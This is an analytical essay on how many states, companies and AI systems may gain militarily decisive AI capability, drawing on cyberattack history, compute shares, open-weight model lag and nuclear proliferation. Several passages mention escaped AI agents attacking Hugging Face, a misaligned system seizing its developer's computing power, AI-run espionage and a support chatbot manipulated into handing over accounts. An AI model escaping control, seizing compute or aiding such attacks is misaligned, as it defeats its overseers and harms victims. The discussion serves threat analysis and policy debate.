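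Two attacks in 2017 spread far beyond what the attackers needed. WannaCry, which the American and British governments attributed to North Korea, appeared on May 12 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment to release them. British hospitals and clinics canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government estimated the health service's losses at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, while the attackers collected less than $150,000 in ransom.

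NotPetya came six weeks later. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to accounting software that most companies in Ukraine used, and it spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational firms with offices there. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. NotPetya even hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

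Both attacks used a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret and that an unidentified group had stolen and published. One agency's discovery thus strengthened at least two other states. Simply counting programs misses this kind of growth in the number of capable actors. If one actor can copy what another has built, many more programs may follow the first successful one within weeks.

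Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but hundreds of thousands of computers still didn't have it. This kind of attack can succeed even if only some of the many people who need to install a fix are late.

Some of the damage was probably accidental, and deterrence can't prevent accidents. Russia could presumably have foreseen some harm outside Ukraine, but it is hard to believe it wanted to hit Rosneft. The United States and its allies responded to NotPetya with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. A New Jersey appeals court later ruled that Merck's insurers couldn't refuse to pay by calling the attack an act of war.

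NotPetya's ten billion dollars in damage was still tiny compared with a catastrophe, at about one eight-thousandth of world GDP in 2017. Halving GDP would have taken about 4,000 attacks as damaging as NotPetya that year, and similar losses for a decade afterward.

### What has AI changed?

Smeets considers the shortage of skilled people the main obstacle to building a cyber force, and it is also the obstacle AI seems most likely to reduce. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a much more ambitious operation, in which a group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the same product against about 30 companies and government agencies. The AI did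 an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few important points.

If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns, but the remaining decisions might take as long as before. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets, and the model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. The group used 2025 models, though, and current ones are much better at long technical tasks.

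No surge in cyber operations has yet appeared in the public record. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues recorded 162 operations in the second quarter of 2026, 14 percent fewer than in the first quarter and below the long-term average. They reported that the share of incidents involving a previously unknown software flaw had roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3 percent, but that is a rise from about three incidents to about five, which could easily be chance. One extortion group used AI agents to sort through what it had stolen. AI systems also became new targets for attackers. In May, someone tricked Meta's customer-support chatbot into handing over well-known people's Instagram accounts.

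These numbers cover only attacks that became public. AI might also make a typical operation more effective without increasing the number of operations. Rottinger, Hemmelskamp and Zettl-Schabath (2026) found in *Cyber Conflict Briefing* that the average intensity of operations worldwide was 3.13 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with a historical average of 2.94. The difference is small, and they don't attribute it to AI.

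Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 or the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed the same month. Escaped agents like the ones responsible should be counted as attackers, but counts of states, criminals or cyber commands don't include them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes.

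Amazon found attempts to exploit PHP2Shell as early as October 17, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, who also noted that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, Constantin (2026) reported on October 22 in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Dozens of experts said much the same to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*. Most of the published attack programs worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still reported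 no sign of widespread success.

This looks like a narrow win for defenders. They found the flaws, but someone was apparently trying to exploit them before the fixes came out. The fixes also protect only the servers whose owners install them. If 99 percent of a million servers are patched within a week, 10,000 are still exposed.

Much of the disruption came from fear of the attack. Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. That was probably sensible given what they knew. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then withdrew the report because it had seen only failed attempts. A mistake like that is harmless if it leads someone to take a website down for a day, but it would be much more dangerous if it led to a counterattack.

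### Would deadlier weapons behave the same way?

Some of what makes cyber conflict hard to control would apply equally to engineered pathogens or powerful AI models. Both consist largely of information, so a thief can copy them as easily as the stolen American hacking tool. Plutonium, by contrast, can't be copied, so each new owner has to make it. A pathogen can also spread further than its maker intended, as NotPetya did, and defending against it depends on millions of people acting in time. A vaccine takes months at best, whereas PHP's maintainers had a fix ready within days.

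Even if a thousand groups could make a pathogen, there probably wouldn't be hundreds of releases a year just because there are hundreds of cyberattacks. Most cyberattacks are thefts, and thieves want their victims to stay solvent enough to pay. Extortionists might threaten to release a pathogen, but few people could profit from releasing one.

Frequent attacks would also be too dangerous if each could cause a catastrophe. With 659 attacks a year, even a 1 in 10,000 chance per attack would make the yearly risk about 6 percent. Cyber defenders can let most attacks happen and learn from the ones that succeed. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days, but people killed in a catastrophe can't be brought back.

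Governments' calm response to cyberattacks may be the feature of cyber conflict least likely to carry over to catastrophic attacks. In the second quarter of 2026, about 44 percent of recorded cyber operations had no publicly identified culprit, and some apparent criminals turn out to work for states. Governments can tolerate this uncertainty because they rarely need to respond quickly, or at all. If an attack killed a million people, the evidence might be just as poor, but governments would face enormous pressure to retaliate against somebody.

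## How many actors will hold militarily decisive AI capability?

The number of actors with militarily decisive AI capability depends on how "militarily decisive" is defined, just as the number of states with cyber forces depends on what counts as a cyber force. The term could mean an edge large enough to defeat every rival, or enough power to cause a catastrophe regardless of what rivals have.

At most one actor can be strong enough to beat all the others, and often none is. (If striking first is enough to win, two rivals can each be able to beat the other, like Schelling's gunmen, but only until one of them strikes.) The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none could safely disarm the other eight. Far more actors can become powerful in absolute terms, because one actor can gain that kind of power without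 taking it from another.

As far as the public knows, no AI system yet gives its owner either kind of power. We can still ask who would probably gain it first and how soon others would follow.

### The leaders in late 2026

Three American companies make the best public models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October on a capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind.

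Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding the first day a public proprietary model had matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

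The lag depends on when you measure it. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. If an equally competitive model came out every four months, the lag would range from about two to six months. The true lag may also be longer, because companies can reach a score privately before they release anything, and developers can train their models to do well on public tests.

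*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack capability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested models on short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It warned that open-weight models might not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) came later but used different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's estimate.

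A lag of a few months keeps the number of actors with an edge small, but does little to limit how many have AI that is powerful in absolute terms. A model the size of Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, takes up about 550 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. That fits on one server with eight large AI chips, which thousands of organizations could buy or rent. Smaller models spread the same capabilities even further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

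Suppose today's best model were enough to cause a catastrophe, and each holder had a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing one. With three holders, the yearly risk would be 0.3 percent. If an equally capable open-weight model reached 3,000 holders six months later, the yearly risk would be 95 percent, even if the original three had much better models by then.

One server may not be enough for militarily decisive capability, however. A group that wants to design a pathogen might need only one copy of a very capable model, along with a laboratory and people who can use it. Disabling a rival's armed forces might take a million copies running at once, which only the owner of a large data center could manage. Whether open-weight models create thousands of capable actors or hardly any depends largely on whether decisive capability takes closer to one copy or a million.

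Some harmful uses don't require the best model or much money. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks are far from a catastrophe, but they work because the victims haven't installed the fix, whether or not someone else has a better model.

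### Who controls the computing power?

The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and its share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. It had three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centers in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

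Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted its cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power its computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the data center's computing power equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

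That is only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But it would have matched the largest site in August 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger gives Huawei no edge over its American rivals, but Huawei could use it for almost anything that the 2024 site could do then, and with better software.

Horinger may fall further behind the largest site in relative terms even as it grows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and if that continues, Horinger will have about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity by then.

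Ownership is also concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Companies don't always use the chips they own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's total. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the rest. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

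Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so whether they could act independently depends partly on whether an owner such as Amazon would notice an attack and shut down the servers in time.

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world "currently bipolar" at the level of states. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in command of China's AI companies, so they and the Chinese state can reasonably be counted as one actor. The United States is harder to treat as a single actor, because the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while still using the company's model in military operations.

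### How many models will there be by 2028?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various amounts of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They projected that the computing power devoted to AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

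| Models | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above any fixed threshold of training computation rises quickly, while the number close to the largest model stays about the same. The first number matters if decisive capability depends on absolute power, and the second if it depends on an advantage over rivals, to the extent that training computation measures either.

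The number of models near the top stays stable mostly because the method assumes that smaller models always get the same share of computing power relative to the largest one. The number itself depends on how much of each year's training computation the largest model uses, which Kumar and Manning assumed was between 5 and 50 percent. At most two developers could train a model that size if it used 50 percent, and up to twenty could if it used 5 percent.

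They expected more developers to compete at the largest scale, including newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. That expectation now looks doubtful. xAI has agreed to rent its entire first large data center to Anthropic. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web, but Kimi still leads the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.

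Kumar and Manning's forecast counts models, and the number of actors could be much smaller or much larger. If each leading company releases four models a year, fifteen new models in a year would come from only about four companies. But a single open-weight model can supply thousands of users. Their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data from those years, so the match is little evidence of how well it predicts future counts.

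### Why access spreads while the leader stays ahead

A fixed amount of training computation also yields more capability each year, so the table probably understates how fast absolute power will spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leader. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described the same two effects for training data.

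The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the most advanced models got cheaper at that rate, a capability that first required a $1 billion training run would cost $5 million after four years and $25,000 after eight. A company that spent $1 billion after four years would get what would originally have cost $200 billion. Leading companies have also raised their spending much faster than everyone else, which widens their lead further.

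The leader's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is of little use. The same may be true of weapons, because an actor that can already kill most of the world's people gains little from a deadlier one. The leader's edge would then matter mainly for defense. Pilz and colleagues think the best models could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one had designed.

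An actor can also become capable by stealing a model, without waiting for costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might steal a leading model's parameters. If each of three leading companies had a 10 percent chance a year of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 percent. With fifteen companies it would be 79 percent. Having more leading developers therefore increases the number of capable actors directly and also makes it more likely that someone else steals a model.

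Open release depends on a few companies' decisions. If Amazon, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers all stopped publishing their weights, the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones could grow from months to years, though the companies could not take back the models they had already released.

A runaway lead would reduce the number of actors with an edge to one. Segal notes that if advanced models can help improve AI itself, the followers may never catch up. The leader's edge could grow even if its lead in months stayed the same. If AI research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years at the earlier pace. But the leader would still have to turn that progress into a military advantage before its rivals could respond, and factories, weapons and armies change much more slowly than software.

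### Forecasts for states

Chip supply is the main reason to expect the number of leading states to stay small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's, so Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls deny China the best chipmaking machines.

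Smuggling might not do much to change this. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will own about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 percent, and all other countries outside the United States 11 percent, which leaves about 69 percent for the United States. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has predicted that the American share will reach 80 percent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). The independent forecast deserves more weight because Bessent's government wants his prediction to come true. In either case, no third state would come close to the United States or China unless Europe or some other group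 of countries pooled their resources.

But computing power is a poor guide to how good a country's models are. China is about four years behind in chips but only about three months behind in public models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes this to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November 2026, the American government and AI companies moved to block all three.

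If they succeed, China's lag will probably grow unless Huawei's chips can fill the gap. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. But serving users is easier than training a new model, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question how close China is to training its best models entirely on domestic chips. China could still plausibly stay three months behind or soon be years behind.

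### When does an AI system count as another actor?

An AI system whose goals differ from its operator's counts as another capable actor only if it could cause a catastrophe and has computing power that nobody could take away in time. Nothing suggests that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were close to that capable.

Losing control of an AI system doesn't always increase the number of actors. If an escaped system seized all of its developer's computing power, it would replace the developer as an actor. If the developer still controlled other copies, there would be two actors instead of one.

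Kumar and Manning's median of 15 new models a year near the top gives a rough idea of how quickly such actors could appear. If each model independently had a 2 percent chance of becoming one, the chance of at least one would be 26 percent in a year and 70 percent over four years. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the chances would not be fully independent, because models that share training data and methods would tend to fail together. A single open release could add many actors, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to pursue different goals.

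### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

Forecasts of how a dangerous technology will spread have been badly wrong before. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy described a possible 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". More than 60 years later, only nine do. The number has grown by about 1.3 percent a year since 1963, while reaching even 15 by the end of the 1970s would have required about 8 percent a year.

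Kennedy was giving a warning while pressing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. A warning that leads people to act can prevent the outcome it describes, so it is somewhat unfair to judge it as a forecast.

Several countries that could have become or remained nuclear powers did not, so a forecast based only on technical ability would have counted too many. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs. Sweden abandoned its program. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

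Bomb material also stayed difficult to make. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. Large data centers are also hard to hide. Cottier and Bye could find and measure Horinger from satellite images, though the high end of their estimate was about four times the low end. A treaty limiting the training of the largest models could therefore work in some of the same ways as nuclear inspections, if the leading states wanted one.

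Governments may want to stop the spread of advanced AI less than they wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but giving up advanced AI would mean giving up products that people use every day. Alliances may also encourage the spread of AI. American protection gave Japan and South Korea a reason not to build a bomb, but according to Segal, both now hope to develop some AI strengths of their own, partly to depend less on Washington and Beijing.

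The nuclear record is a better guide to how many states and companies will train the most advanced models than to how many actors will be able to use slightly older models. The number of nuclear states has sometimes fallen, because a government can dismantle its bombs and let inspectors check, but nobody can find and delete every copy of a released model.

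## Would a world with fewer capable actors be safer?

Governments have worked for decades to keep the number of nuclear states small, and some people want to do the same with advanced AI. Fewer actors means fewer possible wars, accidents and thefts. But an actor with no rivals could do whatever it liked to everyone else, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

### The case for more actors

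An aggressor with several rivals may have to beat all of them. If the strongest of five powers has 40 percent of the world's military strength and the others have 15 percent each, it can defeat any two of them but not all four together. Coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler, but only after years of war and, in Hitler's case, tens of millions of deaths. If an aggressor had a weapon that could disarm a rival in an afternoon, the coalition would have to form before the attack.

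Deutsch and Singer expected ties among several great powers to be looser and safer than ties between two. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, adds reasons that apply especially to AI, one of which is that many independent teams find more flaws than one. AI companies attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but after release the public has often found problems they missed. If each tester has a 30 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, one tester misses it 70 percent of the time, while ten independent testers all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. The benefit is smaller if the testers rely on similar models. Attackers are also looking for the same flaws.

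Another reason is that no single failure decides everything. The essay's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to what it needs. An attacker who takes over one program can reach only what that program could. Systems built this way withstood a challenge from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But the example supports the other side almost as much, because the core keeps the programs from harming one another, and the nearest equivalent for states would be a world government.

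Political power raises a similar issue. Suppose any government has a 10 percent chance of becoming a brutal dictatorship in the next century. With one world government, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone ends up under a dictatorship. With nine independent governments, the chance that at least one becomes brutal is 61 percent, but the chance that all nine do is one in a billion. Having several governments is a great advantage as long as a bad one can ruin only its own territory. If any of the nine could destroy the rest, the 61 percent chance would matter more than the one-in-a-billion chance.

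The essay also argues that unipolar rule has historically accompanied totalitarianism and genocide. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the examples must come from regimes that concentrated power at home while facing rivals abroad. These examples are good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous, but they also suggest that having many states doesn't prevent it.

Finally, trying to become the only power may start a war. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reply that China could watch such a project by satellite and would have reason to attack it, because the United States might either succeed or lose control of what it built. In the nuclear era, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed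 preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's weapons program in the early 1960s. Neither case led to an attack, so these examples are better evidence that people consider preventive war than that they start one.

### The case for fewer

Bostrom argues that states often fail to solve even problems they all recognize. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that an accident or a crisis could destroy them. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A global authority strong enough to enforce a ban could order every state to dismantle its weapons, then send inspectors to check. It might keep a small arsenal in case anyone cheated. Bostrom adds that if the only goal is to prevent devastation,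 one superpower dominant enough to impose such a scheme in an emergency would also be sufficient.

Some Americans would like that superpower to be the United States, a goal that is unlikely to reassure China. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might temporarily be the only ones with the most powerful models, and might turn this into a lasting advantage. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a similar argument, that the United States could use its lead to establish Enlightenment values worldwide before China catches up.

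The essay accepts that a world of many AI powers has serious dangers of its own. Many actors might gain the means to attack civilization with engineered pathogens or cyberweapons, someone might always be about to attempt a takeover, and actors pursuing their own interests could leave everyone worse off.

Someone can want fewer capable actors without wanting only one. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal a "Multipolar Strategy". They want a few superpowers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and all of them to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

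### Where the total risk is lowest

A simple formula can combine the two dangers. Suppose the chance that one actor seizes control of everyone else in some fixed period is 10 percent divided by the number of actors, n, and each pair of actors has a chance c of a catastrophic conflict in the same period. As long as the risks are small, the total is roughly

10%/n + c × n(n−1)/2

| Capable actors | c = 0.5% | c = 2% | c = 6% |
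|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 9.3% | 21% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 38.5% |

The safest number of actors is three if c is 0.5 percent, two if it is 2 percent, and one if it is 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. Much of the dispute about how many actors would be safest is about what those values are.

Under the formula, total risk is lowest with only a few actors unless c is very small. Adding a second actor lowers the total only if c is less than half the takeover risk from a lone actor. A third lowers it only if c is less than a twelfth of that risk, and a ninth only if c is less than 1/576 of it. For the best number of actors to be ten times larger, conflict between each pair would have to be about a thousand times less likely.

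This result depends on every pair of actors being dangerous, but the number of recorded interstate disputes grew only a little faster than the number of states. If each actor after the first adds a fixed 0.5 percent to the risk of conflict, the total risk is lowest with four or five actors.

The other assumption, that takeover risk falls in proportion to 1/n, may overstate the benefit of having many actors. If every actor has its own 10 percent chance of attempting a takeover, or of losing control of an AI that attempts one, then two actors produce twice as many attempts as one. For the total takeover risk to halve anyway, three-quarters of the attempts must fail. With three actors, eight-ninths must fail. Failure rates that high seem plausible for a slow military buildup that rivals can see and counter, but much less so for an AI system that acts within hours.

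The table also omits the risk of changing the number of actors. At c = 6 percent, one actor is safer than two by a single percentage point. If one actor's attempt to eliminate the other had even a 2 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war, the attempt would do more harm than good. I think this risk is the best reason to be wary of aiming for a single actor, because it applies even if a world that already had only one would be safer.

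### Watching everyone

If mass destruction became cheap and easy, Bostrom thinks governments would need to stop people before they acted. In the "High-tech Panopticon" he imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyze the recordings as they arrive and alert an officer to anything suspicious. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP.

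The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide. Catching 99 percent would still leave 80, perhaps enough to destroy 80 cities. If each of the 8,000 could release a pathogen that kills billions, keeping the chance of any release below 1 percent would require the chance of missing each person to be below one in 800,000.

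The system would also catch innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, that would be eight million people, or about a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter. Even reaching that ratio would require cutting false alarms by 90 percent.

Nearly every country would have to take part, because a pathogen made in one country can spread to all of them. If each of 193 countries had a 99 percent chance of running the system properly, the chance that all of them did would be 14 percent. Bostrom therefore pairs this kind of policing with a global authority that could compel states to cooperate.

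Bostrom himself acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he warns, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Better control at home might even make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

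The answer depends partly on how bad a permanent tyranny would be. Suppose a world government would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 5 percent but have a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. That government would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. Since a catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold could leave 85 percent of people alive to rebuild, many would judge permanent tyranny to be far worse.

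The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. In a 2019 interview about AI risk, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and thought that acting early would use up resources that might do more good later.

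Bostrom replies to this kind of argument that the warning might come only hours or days before the danger, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He suggests that governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a future government could switch it on for its own purposes. Hanson's advice to wait seems more reasonable for technologies that need huge data centers, which take years to build in plain view, than for a dangerous recipe that anyone could post online.

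### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

Agreements can limit the number of capable actors. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons. Of the four others that have them now, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then withdrew. No state that joined as a non-nuclear member and stayed in has built a bomb since joining.

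The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks somewhat more effective than it was, because the states that most wanted a bomb had good reason not to join. Iraq and Libya also ran secret weapons programs while they were members. Bostrom credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation with only part of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Still, the benefit may have been large. The 25 nuclear states that Kennedy feared would form 300 pairs, compared with 36 among today's nine.

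The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the existing nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but it does not require them to disarm. The world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000, but no state that had tested a bomb by 1968 has given up all of its weapons. Under a similar deal on AI, most countries would have to trust a few permanent leaders with a technology that may matter far more to their economies than nuclear weapons do.

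Enforcement can also cause wars. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A government determined to keep the number of capable actors small may attack a country that was never going to become capable.

### Tracking chips like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might not need one if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and software built into the chips could report their location.

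Controlling chips is sensible because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Computing power also predicts performance well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

The comparison with uranium works less well once a model exists, because a leading open-weight model can run on a single server with eight chips. Huawei alone is expected to make more than 1.4 million AI chips in 2026. Chip controls could limit who trains the best models and who runs a million copies, but probably not who runs one copy.

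For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models' parameters from theft and to train models to refuse dangerous requests. They compare the second measure to the checks that DNA companies run on orders for known pathogens. Both measures fail if a company publishes an equally capable model, because anyone can then download it and remove the safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause in AI development would work, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger the pause and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A pause within one country is easier to arrange, and the US government reportedly asked for a narrow one in 2026.

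### The dispute over AI and encryption

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

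The New York Times reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). By December 8 the NSA was disputing such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is therefore still uncertain exactly what the agency asked for.

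In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

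The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies. But she argues that people trust encryption because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

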